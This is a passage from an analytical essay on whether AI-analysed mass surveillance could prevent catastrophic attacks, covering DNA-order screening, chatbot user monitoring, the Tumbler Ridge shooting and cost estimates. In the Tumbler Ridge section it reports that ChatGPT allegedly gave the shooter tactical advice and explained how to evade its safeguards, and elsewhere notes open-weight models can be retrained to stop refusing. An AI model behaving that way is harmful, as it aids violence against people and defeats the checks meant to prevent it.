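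The programme is a less conclusive test of population monitoring than it first appears. The NSA collected records on most Americans, but its analysts began with a phone number that already looked suspicious, so this was subject-based analysis using a very large database. The Board's findings are good evidence that collecting everyone's call records in advance adds little to requesting suspects' records when they are needed. They do not show whether software could find an attacker who had no link to any suspect, because the programme did not attempt this. The programme also had no access to what people said, which might reveal a lone attacker.

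### What a language model changes

The objection about missing patterns applies to software that learns from past cases. Developers train a large language model, the type of AI system behind modern chatbots, on an enormous range of text, and a user can then describe in words what to look for without giving any examples of past attacks. An official could list the steps needed to make a particular weapon, supply a transcript or description of somebody's activities, and ask whether the person seems to be following those steps.

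The National Research Council had already accepted part of this reasoning. It thought analysts could sometimes work out what preparations for an attack would look like even if nobody had tried that kind of attack before, particularly where attackers had few ways to hit the target. It treated a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof. A language model could apply the same reasoning to far more material, including free text and transcribed speech. The council had listed such unstructured data among the difficulties because so much of the data on terrorists comes in that form.

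This seriously weakens the claim that software cannot recognise preparations for an attack without many past examples. It also weakens Jonas and Harper's comparison with direct marketing, where companies with plenty of data are typically wrong about more than 90 per cent of the people they target. A retailer predicts whether a stranger will visit its new shop, whereas a freedom tag would observe what somebody was already doing.

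Even with AI analysis, attackers would be just as rare, and innocent people would still do things that resemble preparation for an attack. A biologist may culture a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine. The National Research Council separates capability from intent. Equipment, purchases and training are evidence of what people could do, but analysts have to infer what they mean to do, often from who they associate with and what they read. The council's committee warned that suspecting people on those grounds was a step towards guilt by association and thought crime. Watching people's behaviour more closely may not help much. The committee found fairly strong scientific support for links between outward signs and simple emotions, weak support for links to deception, and none for links to terrorist intent. Those findings date from 2008, but better software can detect intent from behaviour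 only if intent produces outward signs.

A language model does not solve the problem of ground truth either. It might produce plausible reasons for each judgement, but with so few real attackers to check against, its operators would not know how many it was missing. They might learn that it had missed someone only after an attack. It also would not have solved the FBI's problem in August 2001, when the bureau had the right names but assigned only one agent.

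Schneier's emphasis has changed since 2006, when he wrote that data mining meant giving up privacy and getting no security in return. In *AI and Spying* (2025), he repeats his 2023 prediction of mass spying, including searches for everyone who is plotting a crime. He says the systems are improving at astonishing rates, but he gives no figures for their accuracy and does not return to his earlier argument about false alarms.

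The two positions are compatible because AI could make mass spying much more powerful without making it good at preventing rare attacks. Software might summarise what everyone is saying without being able to tell which of the many people discussing bombs intends to build one. It would probably be better at finding people who plan to attend a protest, since there are more of them and most have no reason to hide their plans.

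### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The National Research Council suggested testing the software by adding records of invented terrorists, or the real records of the 11 September hijackers, to a large database and checking whether the software finds them. It considered success on past attacks only a minimum requirement, because such success would not show that the software could recognise something unprecedented. Testing on past attacks is even weaker evidence for language models, because their training text probably includes accounts of 11 September, so a model might recognise the hijackers without being able to recognise anybody else.

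A more convincing trial would monitor a large group of volunteers and secretly ask a few of them to prepare harmless mock attacks of kinds the system's developers had not seen. A separate team with the same budget would work from tips and ordinary records. The organisers would count how many mock attackers each side found in time to stop them, how many innocent people it flagged and how long it took to clear them. Some of the mock attackers should have no connection to any suspect. If the AI system found these people and the investigators did not, Jonas and Harper's advice would have a serious gap. If the system found hardly any, or found them only by flagging more innocent people than officers could check, the case for watching everyone would lose its main support.

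Auditors with access to classified files could supplement the trial by repeating the Board's exercise on systems already in use, checking in each case whether a targeted request would have produced the same result. They could also compile the missing figures on how many attackers were known beforehand and how many other people were known equally well.

The near-perfect prevention that Bostrom's argument requires would be hard to demonstrate, even with a very successful trial. If a system caught all 300 mock attackers in 300 independent tests, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident only that its miss rate was no more than about one in 100. On the assumptions used earlier for a residual of 8,000, that miss rate would leave about half the risk of devastation. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the system would have to catch about 3,000 mock attackers in a row, and real attackers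 might be harder to catch than volunteers.

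## The case for controlling materials, laboratories and AI services instead

Most ways of killing very large numbers of people require things that few people have. Someone making a dangerous virus, for example, would need its genetic material, a suitable laboratory and a good deal of expertise. Access controls are checks where people obtain or use dangerous materials, equipment, laboratories or AI services.

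The argument for these controls is that a few points of access are easier to watch than billions of people, and that the watching can be more accurate. A company that makes DNA to order already knows what each customer has asked for, so checking orders requires no cameras. Checking fewer people also produces fewer false alarms. If a check wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag about eight million people worldwide, but only about 100 among the 100,000 customers of a specialised industry. Those customers can also usually document what they are doing, which is harder for somebody flagged because a freedom tag misread a hand movement.

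An access control can deny attackers what they need, and it can separately alert the authorities to the attempt. If a supplier refuses a suspicious order but does not report it, the customer can try another supplier and the police do not learn of the attempt.

### Partial protection

Bostrom himself recommends several access controls, mostly in biology. He suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some types of laboratory, licences to discourage do-it-yourself "biohacking", and limits on access to some advanced instruments and information. He would also have a small number of closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis (making DNA to a sequence the customer specifies) as a service, rather than let anybody buy a synthesis machine.

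Bostrom says these measures offer only partial protection, against a limited set of dangerous inventions. They work when an attacker needs something scarce, and perhaps only for a time. He expects some destructive technologies to be hard to use at first. For several years, perhaps only bioscientists in one kind of laboratory could use them, and closer screening of job applicants could then make "a meaningful dent" in the risk. Once an average person can master the technology, screening laboratory staff no longer helps much. He values the delay mainly because governments could use it to prepare something more lasting.

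How long the delay lasts depends partly on policy. If companies sell cheap synthesis machines to everyone, a government cannot easily get them back, which is why Bostrom advises people to think twice before speeding up their development. Ćirković goes further, arguing that it makes more sense to direct technological development at the source, because surveillance, policing and governance all respond to a dangerous technology after it has appeared. Keeping synthesis in the hands of a few providers would be a modest example of this, because it would preserve a point of control that might otherwise disappear.

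### Screening DNA orders and laboratory staff

Before making any DNA, a provider that screens orders compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A close match can be innocent, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives and vaccine researchers need dangerous sequences. A specialist therefore looks at what the sequence does. The provider also checks that the customer exists, works for a real institution and has a plausible use for the order. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, refuse or contact the authorities.

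Screening DNA orders is much easier than recognising an attacker from video, because the software compares one sequence with others and doesn't have to infer intent. Intent matters only for the few orders that match a dangerous sequence, and a person can then ask the customer about it.

Rules requiring companies to screen have lagged behind the screening technology. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to screen both orders and customers, but other companies don't have to follow its rules. In 2024 the US government adopted a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from providers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A condition on federal funding also doesn't cover customers who receive none, which gives attackers a reason to avoid such funding.

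Even a universal obligation to screen orders would leave gaps. Comparing orders with known threats may miss a dangerous genetic sequence that resembles none of them. Customers with a machine in their own laboratory also avoid an outside company's checks, unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine. Relying on a few providers, as Bostrom prefers, addresses both the machines and the companies that do not screen, but it does not help with sequences that nobody has recognised as dangerous.

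Laboratory vetting applies to people who will have direct access to dangerous material. In the United States, the FBI checks anyone who wants to handle listed pathogens and toxins against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must also assess whether these employees are reliable, both before and after hiring them. There are few enough of these employees for supervisors to know them personally, which would be impossible in a system that monitored a whole country.

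But a record check only finds people who already have a record. The FBI concluded that a long-serving researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Continued monitoring might detect a change in someone's behaviour, but it relies on colleagues being willing to report it. Two-person rules and good inventories make it harder for one employee to remove material unseen, and they don't depend on predicting anyone's character.

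### How AI companies monitor their users

The companies that run chatbots control access to expertise. Their models can explain difficult laboratory work to attackers as well as students, so the companies monitor what users write. OpenAI's ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so its monitoring is a working example of AI-analysed monitoring of a large population. It covers only what people type or upload to one company's service, but that can include a lot about their plans.

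According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering historical or educational questions. Separate automated systems check for signs of misuse, using classifiers (which sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files. OpenAI says that a message that looks harmless alone may be worrying as part of a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations.

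When the software flags an account or conversation, a trained employee reads it in context. The employee can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or send the case for closer review. If an offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to disable the account at once, ban the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a policy page updated in July 2026, also lists milder measures, including warnings and restrictions on access.

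Most cases go no further than the company and the user. Staff investigate a limited number in more detail, assessing the danger against structured criteria, and can consult experts in mental health and behaviour. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

This closely resembles the sequence in Bostrom's freedom-tag vignette, but the company's powers are much weaker. It can withdraw its own product, but only the police can intervene in person. If a ban works, the company can also no longer see what the user is doing, so when it decides to ban someone without calling the police, that may be anyone's last chance to act on the warning.

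### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reports that she then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life. Canadian police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

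OpenAI confirmed to BetaKit that it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities". The Wall Street Journal first reported the ban, and BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public* relays its account. According to the Journal, an automated review flagged messages that included references to gun violence, and employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police but decided not to.

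OpenAI did not refer Van Rootselaar's account to the police because it had not identified "credible or imminent planning" for real violence, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* summarises a rule OpenAI had stated earlier, under which it might contact the police if reviewers found an imminent threat to others.

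The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. In September *Mother Jones* published what it said were her conversations with the chatbot. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) says that, according to the magazine, ChatGPT gave her tactical advice and, on the second account, told her how to get around its safeguards. The magazine did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment. If the magazine's report is accurate, both the ban and the model's refusals failed.

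The failure to alert the police, though, probably matters more to the case for access controls than the failure to keep her out. A person can carry out a shooting without a chatbot, so even a perfect ban might not have prevented this one. A ban would matter more if the attacker needed the model for expertise that was hard to find elsewhere, as might be true of a biological weapon. For attacks that need no special expertise, the monitoring helps mainly by warning somebody.

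The software did rather well as a warning system. It flagged a future killer from her writing eight months before the attack, which is more than the US phone-records programme ever did. But this is one case, and it is known because of what she did later. To judge how useful the flag was, we would need to know how many other users wrote similar things and harmed nobody. We also don't know what the police would have done with a referral. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, told reporters that the attack could have been prevented, but a referral would only have given officers a name and some messages, and they would still have had to decide whether these justified taking action.

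### Moving the threshold

After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had already made its referral threshold more flexible. Its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, explained in a late-February letter to ministers, quoted by Global News, that a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June if the new protocol were applied to it.

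The policy still uses the words "imminent" and "credible". The main change is that reviewers no longer need to find the outline of a plan. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* adds that mental health and behavioural professionals now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to review the separate thresholds its automated systems use to select which conversations employees see. A looser rule for calling the police has no effect on users the software never flags.

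O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed the referral criteria "several months ago", which would mean before the shooting. Global News had repeatedly asked for the date and got no answer. If her description is right, the new criteria were already in force while OpenAI had a record of the banned account, and apparently nobody had applied them to it. By early March, OpenAI faced a request to review previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). Such a review would improve any system of this kind and take little work, because the company already has the records and only has to reread them.

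With a lower threshold, the police will also receive more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that he expected more users to be wrongly flagged. He said any system has to draw a line somewhere between role-play, fantasy and serious intent, and that earlier attempts to report child abuse images automatically had led to reports of parents who photographed their children in the bath. He did not think this ruled out monitoring, but wanted society, rather than private companies, to decide how it should work.

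Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, sees a danger in compulsory reporting. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google actively monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference between emails and chatbot conversations. His comparison points to a weakness in the case for access controls, which is that applying them to a general-purpose AI assistant can come close to monitoring the population. Checking orders for dangerous DNA affects only a small number of specialists, but an enormous number of people use these assistants, and they may do so for tutoring, for medical advice or to write about being angry.

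Limiting what the company looks for could make it wider. A classifier that searched only for detailed help with biological weapons would intrude on fewer conversations than one that searched for any sign of violent intent, but it would have missed Van Rootselaar. Governments that want AI companies to detect ordinary violence are asking for broader monitoring than preventing catastrophic attacks requires.

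Canada has not settled who should set the threshold for reporting users to the police. Its privacy law did not require companies to report troubling behaviour, and Eby called for a national minimum standard. Bill C-34 would give chatbot and social media companies a duty to act responsibly, but it was still before a parliamentary committee on 19 November 2026, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026).

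Outsiders also have trouble checking what OpenAI did. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reported that British Columbia had sued the company in California and that the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's conversations. In October OpenAI went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). But the federal police told CityNews that every company that received their requests had complied. Police access helps a criminal investigation, but it doesn't let independent researchers find out how often the monitoring works.

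### When the means are everywhere

The main objection to access controls is that they stop working once attackers can get what they need without going through a controlled provider. For AI services this can happen quickly, because some developers release open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with suitable hardware run them privately. The developer cannot read the conversations, ban the user or recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

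Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability and open-weight models followed at that pace, the developer's monitoring would control access to the ability for about four months. Closed models would keep improving, so developers could always monitor the most capable systems, but an attacker needs only a model that is good enough. At the same pace, somebody banned from the best closed model in June could expect to download an equally capable open-weight model in October, four months before Van Rootselaar's attack.

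The estimate describes models' general ability, and a particular dangerous skill might spread faster or slower. Developers could leave certain material out of the training data, or decide not to release a model that had the skill. The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers, which most people would have to rent from companies that could check their customers. Still, four months is far less than the several years Bostrom hopes to gain by screening laboratory staff, and it leaves little time to build anything else.

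Even if controls on an AI service failed and a model explained how to make a weapon, an attacker would still need materials and a place to work. Physical controls therefore become more important as expertise gets easier to obtain. Several imperfect checks can also stop more attackers than any one of them alone. If three independent checks each stopped half of the attackers who reached them, one in eight would get past all three. Real checks would probably stop fewer, because an attacker patient and skilled enough to get past one is more likely than average to get past the next.

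Access controls have to meet the same standard that earlier sections applied to monitoring. Of 8,000 would-be attackers, three such checks would let 1,000 through. On the assumptions behind the earlier table, about 77 per cent of the original risk of devastation would remain. This calculation assumes that any of the 1,000 could use the weapon, and access controls may do better by keeping such a weapon out of ordinary people's reach. But they would not work against an invention like "easy nukes", which needs only household objects.

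For known dangers that depend on scarce materials, it makes sense to try the narrower controls first. They cost less and intrude on fewer people, and a government can strengthen them without first building a system to watch everybody.

### Defences that do not need to identify the attacker

Some defences work without anyone knowing who the attacker is or how they obtained the weapon. Better monitoring of disease outbreaks, which Bostrom recommends, is one example, and air filtration is another. A good filter removes airborne particles whether they carry a familiar virus or a newly designed one.

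In a simple model, a room's air mixes evenly and an infected person releases virus at a constant rate. The concentration of virus then settles at a level inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the old. Raising that rate from two to eight room volumes an hour cuts the concentration, and therefore the amount people inhale, to a quarter.

Air filters could help end an epidemic without stopping every infection. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others on average. If cleaner air halved transmission, each would infect 1.5 others, and the epidemic would still grow, but more slowly. If masks and isolation then cut the remaining transmission by 40 per cent, each would infect 0.9 others, and the epidemic would shrink. Policing a weapon that one person can use to start a pandemic leaves no such margin for error, because a single missed attacker may be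 enough to start one.

Detecting outbreaks early gives the other measures more time to work. Laboratories can test sewage for genetic traces of pathogens, including unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common, before doctors notice an unusual illness. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak 15 days earlier means five fewer doublings, so only 1/32 as many people have caught the disease. Sewage monitoring is also surveillance, but a sample pooled from a whole town reveals very little about any one resident.

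Governments would have to install the filters before an attack, and early detection is of little use if nobody is ready to respond. Both would also help against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, so the money would not be wasted if no attacker ever appeared. Neither protects against explosives, and Bostrom notes that adequate protective technology against nuclear weapons may not be possible.

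## Whether machines can do the watching, and at what cost

The only price Bostrom gives for his system is hypothetical. If monitoring one person for a year cost about US$140, states could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks that at that price the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

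At $140 per person, watching eight billion people would cost $1.12 trillion a year. A country that produces $14,000 per person would spend 1 per cent of its output, while one that produces $1,000 would spend 14 per cent. In 2019 Bostrom claimed that cheaper cameras, data transmission, storage and computing, together with better AI, might soon make the system affordable, not that anybody could already build it at this price.

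### Cameras and cables

China already has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), or about one for every 2.3 people. But public cameras mostly cover streets, stations and shops, and somebody making a weapon would probably work indoors. Bostrom's system would instead use wearable tags, which record wherever their wearers go, but it would need billions of new devices and a network to carry the recordings.

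Hong Kong has published detailed costs for a much smaller network. Its police started SmartView, a city-wide camera programme, in 2024. By the end of 2025 they had installed about 5,000 cameras and connected about 6,000 more belonging to other departments and public bodies. They plan to have about 60,000 by 2028 and to add 6,500 by 2031. In March 2026 the legislature's Finance Committee approved HK$4.07 billion (about US$520 million) for the expansion, according to TVB News' *LegCo approves $4.06bn for expanded "SmartView" surveillance network* (2026).

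Only 1 per cent of this money is for cameras, according to the city's security chief, Chris Tang, in The Standard's *Security chief defends 4b hyper compressed budget for CCTV expansion*. The police funding request, Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026), lists optical fibre connections as the largest item, at HK$1.31 billion. Contractors who design and install the system cost another HK$956 million.

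With maintenance and staff, the expansion costs HK$5.69 billion over 11 years. That is about US$9 a year for each of the city's 7.5 million residents, far below Bostrom's benchmark. But it pays for only one camera per 113 residents, and all the cameras are in public areas.

The police expect SmartView to save HK$19.7 million of labour a year from 2028, mainly because officers will spend less time finding and viewing footage. Over the 11 years this covers about 3 per cent of the cost, and the police do not expect to cut any posts. The estimate leaves out the value of preventing crime, so it does not refute Bostrom's suggestion that his system might pay for itself, but it suggests that the savings would have to come from less crime, because SmartView frees little police time.

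A tag would have different costs. If it uploaded modest-quality video at one megabit a second for 16 hours a day, it would send 7.2 gigabytes a day, or 2.6 terabytes a year. Uploading that much would cost $26 a year for each US cent charged per gigabyte. Hong Kong keeps its footage for up to 31 days, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to activate AI facial recognition across expanding SmartView network*. Keeping a tag's video that long would take 223 gigabytes of storage, which would cost $54 a year at 2 cents per gigabyte per month. A $100 device that lasts three years would add $33 a year.

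On these assumptions, about $113 of the $140 would be spent before any software analysed the footage. A state could save most of the upload and storage costs by having the tag analyse its own video and send only the suspicious parts. But the tag would then need a better chip and a bigger battery, and officers could not go back to footage it had discarded.

### The price of looking at everything

AI companies usually charge by the token, a small unit into which their software converts text, pictures or sound. According to the Google documentation quoted in *How does Gemini process videos?*, the company's Gemini software takes one frame from each second of video and converts it into 258 tokens. The software developer Fora Soft, citing Google's guide as of October 2026, says that a coarser setting uses 66 tokens a frame and that sound takes 32 tokens a second.

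Google lists its cheapest Gemini model, 2.5 Flash-Lite, at $0.10 per million tokens of video and $0.30 per million tokens of sound, and charges half as much for batches of work that do not need an immediate answer. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) confirmed in late October that no Gemini model had a lower input price.

At 258 tokens a second, one camera running 16 hours a day (57,600 seconds) produces about 15 million tokens a day and 5.4 billion a year. Processing a year's tokens costs $542. The table shows the annual cost per person at this sampling rate and at lower ones.

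| Frames analysed | Video | Sound | Total | Total at the batch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detailed frame a second | $542 | $202 | $744 | $372 |
| One coarse frame a second | $139 | $202 | $341 | $170 |
| One detailed frame every ten seconds | $54 | $202 | $256 | $128 |
| One coarse frame every ten seconds | $14 | $202 | $216 | $108 |

Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, reached a similar figure with a rougher estimate. He wrote that analysing video with a model like Gemini appeared to cost about 10 cents an hour, which would be $584 a year for 16 hours a day.

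At the price for immediate analysis, the full version costs about five times Bostrom's benchmark, and video alone would meet the benchmark only if a million tokens cost 2.6 cents. The sparser versions come much closer, and two of them cost less than $140 if the analysis can wait. Waiting would be acceptable for a weapon that takes weeks to prepare, but not for one that somebody can assemble in minutes. The software could also skip silence, which would cut the cost of sound from $202 to about $50 if people near the tag talked for only a quarter of the day.

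Sparse sampling saves money but skips most of what happens. According to Google's documentation, even one frame a second may miss the details of fast action. If a tag takes a frame every ten seconds, a two-second handover has a one in five chance of appearing in any frame. Fora Soft advises developers not to reduce the frame rate without knowing how long the important events last. Nobody would know that for an unforeseen weapon.

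Using fewer tokens for each video frame loses detail. According to Google's developer guide *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 models use 70 tokens per frame by default and 280 at the highest setting. Google considers 70 sufficient for most tasks that involve recognising or describing an action. That might be enough to tell that somebody is pouring a liquid but not to read the label on the bottle, which could matter more.

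The table also assumes one camera per person, whereas Bostrom's tag has cameras pointing in several directions. Four cameras at full detail would cost $2,170 a year, not counting sound. The software also looks at each frame only once. A model that can hold a million tokens at a time can take in slightly less than an hour of detailed video with sound, so it would need notes to connect a purchase on Monday with an experiment on Friday. If the software wrote 50 tokens of notes a minute and reread the past week's notes every day, this would add about $20 a year at Google's prices. The harder problem is deciding on Monday that the purchase is worth noting.

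Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, made a comparable estimate for the United States in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He assumed 100 million security cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens, and calculated a cost of about $30 billion a year. This works out at $315 per camera, or a little over $90 per American. Processing a tag at his rate for 16 hours a day would cost $210 a year, between the coarse and detailed versions in the table's first two rows.

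Patel's figure covers only image processing, which AI has made cheap. It leaves out sound and the cost of connecting 100 million cameras, most of which the government does not own. Hong Kong's fibre costs roughly US$3,000 for each camera that the expansion will add. At that price, connecting every American camera would cost $300 billion, ten times Patel's annual estimate. The true cost would be much lower because many American cameras are already online.

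Using list prices to estimate the cost also assumes that enough computing capacity is available to buy. A small model with four billion parameters performs about eight billion arithmetic operations per token. If two-thirds of the world's people are awake at any time, processing one coarse frame a second for each of them takes about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. The system would therefore need about seven million such chips, or 27 million for detailed frames, and an order that large would probably raise the price.

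### Whether the price will keep falling

Patel says that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. If that continued, processing footage from American cameras would cost $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. The full version of the tag, at $744, would fall below $140 in about nine months. If prices only halved each year, that drop would take about two and a half years.

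Google, by contrast, has raised the price of its cheapest class of model, Flash-Lite, from $0.075 per million tokens in version 2.0 to $0.10 in version 2.5, $0.25 in version 3.1 and $0.30 in version 3.5. But the newer models use fewer tokens per frame, so at the usual settings the cost of analysing a million frames fell from $25.80 with version 2.5 to $21 with version 3.5. Prices for two of the larger Flash models will double on 1 January 2027, according to Morph.

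These prices do not contradict Patel, because he was comparing models of equal ability and the later versions are presumably better. But if prices had fallen at his rate for models as capable as 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released in 2025, an equivalent should now cost about one cent per million tokens. The price-comparison site LM Market Cap lists Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, at four cents. At that price, detailed video would cost about $215 a year. The price does not show whether such a small model would notice the same things in surveillance footage as 2.5 Flash-Lite would.

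Better methods could reduce the cost even if token prices stayed the same. Google has introduced a video-processing method in which the model chooses which parts to examine. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that it used up to 88 per cent fewer tokens in Google's tests, though the test with the largest saving had the smallest gain in accuracy. The method suits someone with a question about a recording, because the question helps the model decide where to look. But a system that watches for unknown preparations has to examine a scene before it can tell whether the scene matters. It could still skip hours in which the wearer sits at a desk and nothing in view changes.

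### What the software can recognise

Software can now search video for behaviour that nobody programmed it to recognise. The Financial Times described such tools in an investigation that the Irish Times reprinted as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, but an officer using the newer ones can type a description, such as two men handing each other a bag, or a vehicle that has passed the same spot repeatedly in a short period. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, Schneier thought the interesting development was this ability to query footage in ordinary language.

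The investigation's main example is Israel's use of AI to analyse millions of hours of footage from Tehran's traffic cameras. Intelligence officers studied the habits of senior officials' bodyguards, which helped them work out where and when Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would meet his closest aides on 28 February 2026, the day he was assassinated.

Israel's surveillance in Iran is strong evidence that software can make a whole city's video searchable, but the officers already knew whom they wanted to find. They also had human informants and, according to CTech's *How Israel’s AI surveillance breakthrough in Iran is reshaping global intelligence*, had reportedly spent years analysing the feeds. A state looking for an unknown attacker would have neither a name nor years of footage that it knew to be relevant.

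Surveillance also sometimes failed to find a known target. During the war in Gaza, Israel and its allies devoted vast resources to finding the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, and even searched crowds for his distinctive walk. Israeli soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military described as a chance encounter, and he was not recognised while a drone filmed his last moments.

Most of the favourable evidence comes from officials who use these tools and companies that sell them. Rotem Abeles, a co-founder of the surveillance company Airis, told the Financial Times that AI had cut this sort of work from days to minutes within a year. That claim is about speed, and the investigation does not report how often the software misses what an officer asked for or returns the wrong scene.

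In Google's tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered about 90 per cent of questions correctly on 1H-VideoQA, a test of understanding long videos, at nearly 10 cents per question, according to PPC Land. If each question covered an hour of video, asking one question about every waking hour would cost about $580 a person a year. The score is impressive for ordinary questions about a video, but it cannot be converted into sensitivity or a false positive rate for detecting attackers, because the test does not involve picking out a rare and deliberately hidden activity from months of ordinary life.

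A useful test would have to include harmless and dangerous activities that look alike. A robbery or a fight is recognisable while it is happening, but preparations for an attack may look like legitimate work, so a model could score very well on footage of street crime and still be useless for detecting such preparations. The test would also need long stretches in which nothing suspicious happens, since these make up nearly all of what a tag would record.

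Hong Kong's police have started with watch-list matching, which means checking faces against those of people they already want to find. This is much easier than judging what somebody is about to do. The police switched on facial recognition in their SmartView CCTV network on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. Officers can search recorded footage for a suspect or ask for a live alert when a missing person passes a camera. Biometric Update says the live alerts can also cover "persons of interest".

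The Standard's *Hong Kong police to introduce AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that police will assign facial recognition to particular cameras when a case warrants it, because running it continuously takes heavy computing resources, according to Superintendent Raymond Cheng. The Financial Times's sources described the new video search tools as orders of magnitude more sophisticated than facial recognition. If a wealthy city rations facial recognition, the simpler task, across tens of thousands of cameras, continuous interpretation of millions of tags is probably further off than the token prices suggest. The limit in Hong Kong may partly reflect how much computing the police chose to buy.

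The police credited SmartView with helping to solve 990 cases by February 2026 and nearly 2,200 by November, all before they switched on facial recognition. These figures suggest that recorded footage helps detectives after a crime, but they do not show how many of the cases detectives would have solved anyway, or whether the cameras prevented any crimes. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge the facial recognition software. When reporters asked whether it could identify people wearing masks, the police commissioner declined to disclose its limitations because criminals might exploit them, according to The Standard's *Police to activate facial recognition on SmartView security cameras next week* (2026).

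### The people who answer the alerts

AI removes most of the labour that overwhelmed the Stasi, but in Bostrom's design a freedom officer must still review every flagged feed. Suppose each review takes ten minutes, a reviewer works 1,730 hours a year, and an hour of work costs $20. The table shows how many reviewers it would take to monitor eight billion people.

| Alerts per person | Full-time reviewers | Annual cost per person |
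|---|---|---|
| One a year | 770,000 | $3 |
| One a month | 9.2 million | $40 |
| One a week | 40 million | $173 |
| One a day | 281 million | $1,217 |

One alert per person per year is easily affordable. At one a week, the reviewers alone cost more than Bostrom's benchmark for the entire system. The number of alerts depends mostly on the false positive rate, since nearly all of them would concern innocent people. A system that makes one judgement a minute makes about 350,000 a year for each person, and it could flag only one of those to keep to one alert a year.

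The totals assume that alerts arrive evenly and that any reviewer can handle any alert. In practice, some hours would be busier than others, and reviewers would need to understand what people were saying. Supervisors would add to the payroll. In Hong Kong, an officer of at least inspector rank has to approve each facial recognition search, and the officer who requests it has to justify its scope. Checks like these take time, so a government short of staff would be tempted to drop them.

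A better AI model could check the alerts before human reviewers do. At full detail, ten minutes of video and sound would come to about 183,000 tokens. Google's new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, will cost $4 per million input tokens from December 2026, according to Morph, so each check would cost about 73 cents, compared with $3.33 for a human reviewer. If the cheap model flagged everyone once a week, these checks would cost $38 per person per year. The better model could dismiss most of the alerts and reduce the human workload to roughly the level in the table's first two rows.

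This arrangement can reduce false alarms, but it cannot catch an attacker whom the cheap first model missed. The second model would also see the same footage as the first, so if the camera angle hid part of an innocent action and made it look suspicious, both models and the officer might make the same mistake.

Some alerts, say one in 100, would require a visit. At one alert per person a year, that would be 80 million visits worldwide. If each visit took two officers two hours, including travel, the work would occupy about 185,000 full-time officers. The world's police forces could probably supply that many. But a serious lead, such as the email that led the FBI to Najibullah Zazi, takes far more work than a visit.

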